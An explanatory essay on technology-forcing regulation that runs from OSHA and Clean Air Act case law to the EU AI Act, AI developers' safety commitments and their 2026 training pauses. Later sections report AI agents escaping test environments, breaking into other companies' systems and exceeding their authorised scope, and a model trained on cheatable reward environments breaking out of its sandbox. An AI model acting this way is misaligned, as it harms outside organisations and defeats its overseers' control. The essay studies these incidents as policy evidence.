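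Textile companies argued that OSHA must also show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in a 1981 case on cotton dust, which causes lung disease. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Court reasoned that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted more than a feasibility test. In a benzene case a year earlier, the Court had required OSHA to show first that workers probably faced a significant risk. OSHA therefore had to prove that a danger existed and that companies could reduce it, but not that the benefits justified the costs.

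### "Adequately demonstrated" and carbon capture

The Clean Air Act bases limits for new power plants, such as the 1971 sulfur dioxide standard, on technology that is "adequately demonstrated", considering cost. The EPA bears the burden of proof under this provision. In the 1970s the courts let it predict improvements based on a few working plants, as long as the technology was reasonably reliable and not exorbitantly expensive.

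In April 2024 the EPA applied this test to carbon dioxide from existing coal plants and new gas plants. By 2032, coal plants due to run beyond 2038 would have to cut their emissions by as much as they would by capturing 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. New gas plants that ran most of the time faced a similar requirement. The EPA relied partly on a single coal unit at Boundary Dam in Canada, which had captured carbon dioxide since 2014 but had often fallen short of its planned rate.

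States and power companies sued, and in October 2024 the Supreme Court declined to block the rule while the case continued. In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA proposed to repeal it, arguing that 90 percent capture had not been "adequately demonstrated." Neither the statutory wording nor the basic technology had changed, so the meaning of that phrase depends largely on who runs the agency. The deadline was still more than six years away, and a power company that had not ordered equipment had lost nothing by waiting.

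A regulator can also weaken a forcing rule by setting it at a level the worst performer can reach. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Mikva, 1981) upheld a limit of 0.20 grams of soot per mile for diesel cars from 1985, based on a still-experimental filter. In 1979 tests, diesel cars had emitted between 0.23 grams (a small Volkswagen) and 0.84 grams (a large Oldsmobile) per mile. The EPA had chosen a limit that it thought even the worst could meet. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted stricter limits for cars that could do better. Its complaint had some merit, because the Volkswagen was already within 0.03 grams of the limit.

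### State plans that companies could not meet

The Clean Air Act took a different approach to states' plans for meeting the national air standards. Before 1976, appeals courts disagreed about whether a company could defeat a plan by showing that it was infeasible. Adams (1975), in *Duquesne Light Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, thought a company could. He reasoned that if a plan was rejected, the state could still achieve clean air by dividing the cuts differently among polluters.

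Union Electric, a power company, learned in May 1974 that its plants exceeded a sulfur dioxide limit that Missouri had adopted two years earlier. *The Limits of Judicial Review Under the Clean Air Act* (1975) lists the company's reasons for asking a court to review the limit: the Arab oil embargo, scrubbers that did not work well enough, rising installation costs and a lack of finance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1976. It held that the EPA could not reject a state's plan as infeasible, so companies had to argue infeasibility to the state. The EPA did not need to show that any plant had met the limit.

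### The British and German formulas

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. An employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and can decline a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a machine guard would prevent injuries valued at £2,000. The employer would probably have to fit it if it cost £3,000, but not if it cost £100,000. If prosecuted, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and cannot rely on its own poor finances.

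Unlike OSHA's standard, the British test compares costs with benefits, although it is weighted towards safety. But it forces little invention, because an employer can hardly compare the costs and benefits of a precaution that nobody has developed.

German law distinguishes three technical standards, which the Federal Constitutional Court described in a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The lowest is the generally accepted rules of technology, or what most practitioners recognise as sound. The next is the state of the art, a phrase the EU AI Act also uses. In German pollution law it means advanced methods that appear suitable in practice, even if few companies use them. The highest is the state of science and technology, which applies to nuclear plants. A licence applicant must take whatever precautions are necessary according to the latest science, and if engineers cannot yet build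 them, the authority must refuse the licence.

| Wording | Who bears the burden of proof | Can one plant be enough? | May a marginal firm fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To the extent feasible" | OSHA first, then an employer seeking relief | Yes, even if it meets the limit only sometimes | Yes, if the industry survives |
| "Adequately demonstrated" | EPA | Yes, if its results apply elsewhere | Yes, within limits on cost |
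| State air plans after *Union Electric* | Company, before the state | None needed | Yes |
| "Reasonably practicable" | Employer | Yes, if the cost is not grossly disproportionate | Yes |
| German accepted rules | Permit applicant | No, most practitioners must accept the method | Yes, but few should |
| German state of the art | Permit applicant | Yes, if the method suits practical use | Yes, though orders to existing plants must be proportionate |
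| German science and technology | Licence applicant | None needed | Yes, it gets no licence |

### Loose and strict wording

A standard based on accepted practice changes only after most of an industry has changed. If one company invents a safer method, its competitors can keep it out of the standard by not adopting it. The German state-of-the-art test prevents this, but inventors still have no guaranteed customers, as in California in the 1960s.

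Stricter wording can require a company to do what nobody has done, but it gives opponents more to contest. OSHA issued its final vinyl chloride rule about nine months after Goodrich's report, when it had 13 deaths to cite as evidence. It has rarely moved that fast since. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA's standards had taken more than seven years on average. Litigation is only part of the reason, but an agency that expects to defend its evidence on risk and feasibility in court has to spend years collecting it.

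Companies may also doubt that the government will enforce a limit they cannot meet. In the lead case, OSHA's lawyer told the judges that the agency would never try to enforce an impossible standard. He noted that when such problems arose under the Clean Air Act, either the EPA or Congress had made sure that the law reflected what was possible. This reassured the court, but it also gave companies reason to think they might get relief if enough of them failed to comply.

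The vinyl chloride rule partly avoided this problem by requiring workers to wear respirators if engineers failed to reach 1 ppm. Respirators were uncomfortable, but with them OSHA would not have had to choose between closing plants and exposing workers to a carcinogen. OSHA could therefore set a strict limit despite weak evidence that the limit was technically feasible. The EPA had no such fallback for people breathing car exhaust.

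## The EU AI Act: duties tied to the state of the art

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It ties several of its main duties to the state of the art or to what is technically feasible, much as German pollution law does, rather than to numerical limits like the grams per mile that the Clean Air Act set for carmakers. How far it can force companies to develop new safety techniques therefore depends on how officials and courts interpret those phrases.

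### What the clauses require

Articles 8 and 9 apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 8*, these systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The words "generally acknowledged" suggest a technique that most experts already accept. The phrase includes the name of the middle German standard, but its meaning seems closer to that of the lowest. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) would therefore probably not have to adopt a safeguard that only one laboratory had shown to work.

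The Act also gives legal weight to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. This makes compliance more predictable, but it could also keep providers using old methods, because a provider with a better method has to prove that it complies and one that follows an outdated standard has little legal reason to improve.

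Article 9 of the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". If a hiring system wrongly rejects many older applicants and no known method corrects the fault, the feasibility clause would not require the provider to invent one. But if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system, so it has a reason to look for a solution.

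Another paragraph weakens this incentive by limiting Article 9 to risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider could argue that a fault nobody can fix falls outside the article. An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* supported amendments limiting the duty to what was reasonable, because they would make the burden more proportionate.

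Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce the risks they find, and must evaluate the models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, without the qualifier "generally acknowledged". A developer that tests its models poorly must catch up with the best available methods, but the leading developer does not have to improve on its own methods. The requirement for standardised protocols may also hold testing back, since experts can take years to agree on a protocol and developers release new models every few months.

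The strictest wording came in July 2026 with the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. According to a recital (explanatory text before the articles), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider could therefore use the best known filter and still break the law because the filter does not work well enough.

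| Clause | Benchmark | Likely effect on technique |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8, high-risk systems | Generally acknowledged state of the art | Follows, and may freeze once standards exist |
| Article 9, high-risk systems | Technical feasibility and acceptable remaining risk | Mostly follows |
| Article 50, marking of AI content | Technical feasibility, cost and acknowledged state of the art | Follows, but spreads known techniques |
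| Article 55, most capable models | State of the art in testing | Forces weaker developers to catch up |
| Article 5, new bans | State of the art and demonstrated results | Could force, depending on what counts as sufficient |

### The Code of Practice and one developer's safeguard

The Act does not define the state of the art for Article 55. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, defines it for companies that choose to sign. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to very few companies. The chairs who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

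In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need "at least the state of the art". The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that model developers accept as the best at a given time. Signatories can use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. For example, a developer may not need the newest test of whether its model can help with biological weapons if a simple test shows that the model knows almost no biology.

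Under this definition, if one developer publishes a better safeguard, the AI Office (the Commission department that enforces these rules) can expect more of the others. Suppose a developer publishes a filter that blocks dangerous questions about pathogens but allows nearly all ordinary questions from biologists. The AI Office could ask other signatories why they do not use it or something equally good. It would not be enough for them to answer that most of the industry uses something worse, though that answer might be enough under Article 8.

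Competitors could still answer that a filter that works on one company's model may fail on theirs, and that the published account may leave out details they need. The code is also weaker than a harmonised standard. The Omnibus recitals describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity, although a signatory can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. A developer that doesn't sign can show that it meets Article 55 in another way.

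The definition may also discourage developers from publishing. A developer that reports an effective but expensive safeguard will find it harder to stop using it later. This is the ratchet effect from Puller's model. As in that model, the developer may still publish if the safeguard would cost its rivals more. Cheap safeguards don't create this problem, so companies may be most willing to share the techniques that least need regulation.

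The benchmark can change without anyone rewriting the code, because "state of the art" means whatever is most advanced at the time. But someone has to decide when it has changed. The chairs wanted the AI Office to issue guidance continually as techniques changed, and to allow emergency updates with immediate effect in very rare cases. The Omnibus requires the Commission and a board of member states' representatives to monitor and evaluate the codes regularly, but doesn't say how often. The AI Office will therefore have a lot of discretion, and companies may not know that the benchmark has changed until the Office questions them.

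### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 is the best current test of these phrases because it requires a specific technical result and is already in force. Providers must mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate so that software can detect them as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable (readable by different companies' tools), robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists exclusions, including source code, very short strings of text and standard editing.

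One method attaches metadata to the file to record where it came from, with a digital signature that exposes tampering. This is reliable while the metadata stays attached, but a screenshot doesn't include it. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound of the content itself. It can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing may damage it.

Text is harder to watermark because there is nowhere to hide a pattern except in the choice of words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often has several good candidates for the next one. In one common design, a secret key divides the candidates at each step into a favoured and an unfavoured half, and the model picks favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A detector with the key counts them. Suppose 50 percent of the tokens in ordinary writing are favoured, compared with 60 percent in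 watermarked writing:

| Text | Favoured tokens expected | Chance that ordinary text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 800 tokens | 480 | About 1 in 100 million |
| 200 tokens | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| 200 tokens, half the effect lost to rewriting | 110 | About 1 in 11 |

The detector almost never mistakes human writing for watermarked text when it has 800 tokens to check, but with 200 it would wrongly flag a few students in every thousand. If the text had been partly rewritten, the result would be useless as evidence. A stronger watermark would help, but it would make the model's word choices worse.

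The Commission published a voluntary code on marking in June 2026, after the AI Office commissioned expert studies of existing techniques. The Commission and the member states' board concluded that no single technique yet has all four qualities, so signatories must generally combine methods, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark as mandatory under the code, although the Commission's guidelines on the law itself do not require several layers of marking. Signatories must also provide ways to detect the marks, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

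The code exempts text passages of fewer than 200 tokens from watermarking. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* reports that the drafters based this threshold on what state-of-the-art techniques can do, and that they accept lower reliability just above it. According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's draft guidelines similarly defined "technically feasible" as what providers can do with currently available technology. A technology-forcing rule would have set a maximum error rate that no watermark could yet achieve and a deadline for providers to meet it.

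The marking rule is therefore technology-following, but it still creates customers for better watermarks, as emission limits did for catalysts. Cost alone doesn't excuse a provider, as Faegre Drinker notes, so a company that had no commercial reason to watermark its text now needs a method. The code could also discourage alternatives to watermarking, because a signatory that found a better method would still have to watermark, or leave the code and prove compliance by itself. American inventors lost interest in coal cleaning after 1979 for a similar reason.

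New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by early August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The signatures show that companies find the code acceptable, but most large systems have been covered only since December, so it is too early to know whether the marks survive ordinary use.

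### The Omnibus delay

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 8 and 9. For systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, the date moved by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, it moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The official reason for the delay was that standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. According to the recitals, keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. This argument is reasonable, especially for small companies, because without a standard a provider has to guess what an authority will accept and may pay for tests that it later has to repeat.

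The argument against the delay is that a deadline also puts pressure on the people who write the standards. Many of them work for companies that the standards will bind, and those companies have less reason to hurry if an unfinished standard postpones their duties. The two codes of practice offer some support for this view, because their deadlines held and the drafters finished shortly before them. The Commission published the general-purpose code about three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply in August 2025, and the marking code less than eight weeks before Article 50 took effect.

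The comparison is imperfect because the Commission organised the drafting of both codes itself, while harmonised standards have to pass through independent bodies that work by consensus. A fixed deadline might have produced standards sooner, or it might have left thousands of companies with legal duties and no agreed way to meet them.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) had proposed a more open-ended delay. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a final limit. California's exhaust programme of the 1960s had a similar trigger. The final law dropped the trigger and kept the fixed dates. This was an improvement, because finishing a standard early no longer brings companies' duties forward. Nobody now gains by finishing one late unless they expect another postponement,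 as some companies probably will after the first.

The EU was waiting for an agreed test, not for a safety technique to become cheaper. Its problem was closer to NHTSA's trouble with its crash dummy than to the carmakers' trouble with catalysts. Research on safer AI would not have solved this problem alone, since someone would still have had to write down how to measure the results.

The delay also exempts more systems from the rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, as are new copies of the same model. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private company can launch a system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. Old American power plants had a similar exemption, though AI companies usually update their products too often to rely on theirs for long.

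### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market in extreme cases.

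The Omnibus added daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for companies that ignore orders about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built on the company's own model. Because these penalties add up with each day of delay, a company cannot treat them as a fixed price for breaking the rule, the way some carmakers treated fuel-economy fines.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined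 informal talks about compliance.

OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test environment. If the exclusion applies, the Act's safety duties would not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, however strictly the AI Office interprets "state of the art".

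Requests for information are an early step, and companies can be fined for misleading answers. These requests also help the AI Office identify the state of the art. With perhaps 15 developers to compare, it can learn which of them uses the strongest safeguards and ask the others why theirs are weaker. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and the Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. The AI Office could therefore rely less on companies' own tests than the EPA did in 1972, if developers give it enough access and it can hire people who know how to use that access.

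## AI developers' own promises to wait for safeguards, 2023 to 2026

Before the AI Act became law, some frontier developers promised not to take further steps with a model until the safeguards they had specified were in place. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) review of the policy. If a safeguard does not exist yet, such a promise works like a technology-forcing rule, except that the company sets the test, judges the result and can rewrite the terms.

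### Thresholds, safeguards and pauses

Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, the company had to introduce stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's parameters. If that protection was not ready, the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

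The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify what much more capable models would need. This meant Anthropic had promised to meet standards before anyone could estimate their cost.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says a Critical model could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but top management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

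Under these promises, an AI developer brings its own deadline closer by making better models, whereas a carmaker in 1971 faced a fixed deadline, because the limits would apply to its 1975 models. A missing safeguard would delay a product the developer wants to sell, which gives it a good reason to start on safeguards early but also a reason to interpret an ambiguous test in its own favor. In 2023 the main penalty for breaking such a promise was a loss of trust.

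### What Anthropic's misuse classifiers cost

Anthropic's classifiers are models that screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and block what they detect. The company says it developed them to comply with its level 3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. It has published their costs twice, so they are the best available test of whether a promise made a safety technique cheaper.

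*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant.

A year later Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 percent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the old system with three newer ones:

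| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cheap first check, then a better classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final system, with a probe as first check | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already calculates while writing an answer, so running it takes almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier for closer examination.

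The cost fell by a factor of nearly 30 in about a year, while the cost of scrubbers took two decades to halve. From the most expensive system to the cheapest, the cost fell about 43-fold. The probe contributed a factor of 8, checking in two stages a factor of 1.8, and newer underlying models and more efficient software a factor of 3. The improvements to models and software had little to do with safety research, and Anthropic would probably have made them anyway.

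In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 percent of traffic with the old system to 0.05 percent with the new one. They also compare the 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent from 2025, which makes the improvement look much larger, but the 2025 figure was an increase in refusals measured on a small sample. The figures count every blocked request, including any that really were dangerous.

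Protection does not seem to have weakened. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. At the old rate they would have found about four, and the chance of finding one or none would have been roughly 1 in 9, so luck may explain some of the difference.

Anthropic credits its policy with the classifiers, which is plausible because a company that has to filter its traffic has a commercial reason to make the filter cheaper. The promise only needed to make the filter compulsory, as emission limits did for catalysts. However, Anthropic might have built filters without any promise, since a customer making a weapon with its model would be a disaster for the company. Researchers had also been studying probes since at least 2016. OpenAI uses a cheap first check too, but it had made a similar promise, so its example doesn't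 show what a company without one would have done.

The promise also did not ensure that Anthropic used the classifiers everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and an outside inspector might have found it sooner.

### The February 2026 rewrite

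In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause whenever safeguards were missing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

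Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it says American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth instead. It thought one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

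Anthropic says it met level 3 at "reasonable costs". It changed the promise before reaching a level where the costs might not be reasonable. It could have kept the old promise in name by defining level 4 so that compliance was easy, and it deserves some credit for refusing. But it now commits itself only to steps that are "difficult but still achievable", which amounts to a feasibility clause that the company interprets for itself. It also publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and issues a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

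The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure, an explanation he finds oversimplified but not wrong. In Anthropic's defence, the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar promises. Some critics reply that employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding.

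The critics have the stronger argument about forcing technology. A commitment has to be credible to steer research, and a promise that a company can withdraw when compliance gets expensive gives engineers and suppliers little reason to invest in expensive safeguards. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. It had the same freedom under version 3.0, but this is much weaker than an obligation to pause.

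### The pauses of 2026

Within weeks of dropping the pledge, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the freeze came in April and lasted roughly a month. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it flagged over 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

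To find out how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, it tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. The result supports checking environments, but because the experiment used an extreme concentration of bad ones, it cannot show how much harm the freeze prevented.

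Also in April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. More pauses followed:

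| When | Developer | Work that stopped | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | The July incidents |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Hugging Face breach and the abilities of a new model, Astra |
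| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A model had reached the internet through a configuration error |
| Autumn | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards |

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Reuters reported that month that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had still not released GPT-6.1 Astra when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) on 18 November.

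### Promises, incidents or fear of regulation

OpenAI's Astra model provides the best evidence that a promise caused a pause. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted without proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, and Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

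But the breach had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names both developments as reasons for the company's new measures. We can't know whether the threshold alone would have been enough to prompt them. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes it announced made the safeguards stricter, but the company could also loosen its rules when a model reaches the top threshold.

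Incidents explain most of the other pauses better than the promises do. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training in September directly after a model got onto the internet, and restarted 11 days later. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge by August and stopped work anyway. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress points out that Anthropic started reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, although its own earliest incident dated from April. OpenAI's disclosure therefore led to the discovery of a problem that Anthropic's own procedures had missed for about three months. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of such severe misbehaviour, and a promise that depends on tests cannot trigger a pause over a danger the tests miss.

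Anthropic took the April measures before anyone had discovered these incidents. It says it acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defences: its new model, Mythos, was capable enough that well-resourced attackers might try to steal it, and employees were using many more autonomous agents. A company would want to protect its most valuable asset from theft even if no promise or law required it.

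Fear of regulation is the hardest cause to assess. On 2 August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to impose fines, which fits the timing of OpenAI's August measures. But the Office sent its first requests for information later that month, and the letter from Casar's office cites Anthropic's statement of 31 August, so neither the requests nor the letter can have caused the first pauses. The companies may still have hoped that visible restraint would prevent stricter rules. Nothing they published settles this, and a company with that motive would have little reason to announce it.

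OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing used by the models it monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic's first classifiers added a similar amount in 2025. The computing needed for monitoring might fall as it did for those classifiers, but following an agent through a long series of actions is harder than checking a conversation for a few kinds of dangerous knowledge.

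Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The training pauses with published lengths lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes by late October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

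By December OpenAI was asking for rules that would also bind its competitors. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a proposal to require every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed thresholds. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and said its own pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Judge Leventhal saw much the same problem for Ford in 1973. The proposal left open where the first threshold should lie and how a company would pass the check.

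## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Scrubbers got cheaper with use, the vinyl chloride rule cost about a quarter of the forecast, and Anthropic cut the computing its classifiers need by a factor of nearly thirty. From these cases alone, one would expect safety requirements to cost less than companies fear. Researchers have tested this on larger sets of rules by comparing each rule's forecast cost with an estimate made after companies complied.

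### Forecast and actual costs across many rules

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined regulators' cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. It generally counted a forecast as accurate if it came within 25 percent of the later figure. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only three.

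A rule's total cost can fall below the forecast because the rule achieved less than planned. Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all, but half of them ignore the rule. The total comes to $10 million, so the forecast looks like double the actual cost. But each plant that complied spent what the regulator expected, and the public got half the protection. Steel companies similarly spent far less than forecast under OSHA's coke-oven rule, mainly because they did not fully comply.

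The bias largely disappears for the main American agencies when costs are compared per unit of pollution removed. In the working paper behind the article, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) examine 25 rules and count six overestimates and six underestimates by the EPA and OSHA together. State and foreign agencies overestimated unit costs in six cases out of seven. Regulators also overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

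The Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 study of workplace rules gave a more one-sided result. According to Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, the study covered eight OSHA standards, and OSHA's forecast was above the actual cost wherever the two could be compared. Two of the rules may have saved companies money. OSHA had to convince judges that compliance was feasible, so it based its forecasts on conventional equipment and paid little attention to what companies might invent.

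Simpson, an economist at the EPA, also summarises surveys by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, the economist Hart Hodges and the White House Office of Management and Budget. Together they suggest that companies' own forecasts are less reliable than the government's:

| Survey | Whose forecasts | Rules compared | Forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 (capital costs) | Industry | 5 | 4 |
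| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 (capital costs) | EPA | 5 | 3 |
| Hodges, 1997 | Industry | 12 | 12 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Agencies | 28 | 14 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | Agencies | 40 | 16 |

In 11 of Hodges's 12 cases, the forecast cost was more than double the later cost. Companies have a reason to exaggerate costs, but they may also not know the cheapest method until they have to look for it. The surveys overlap, and the Office of Management and Budget took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues.

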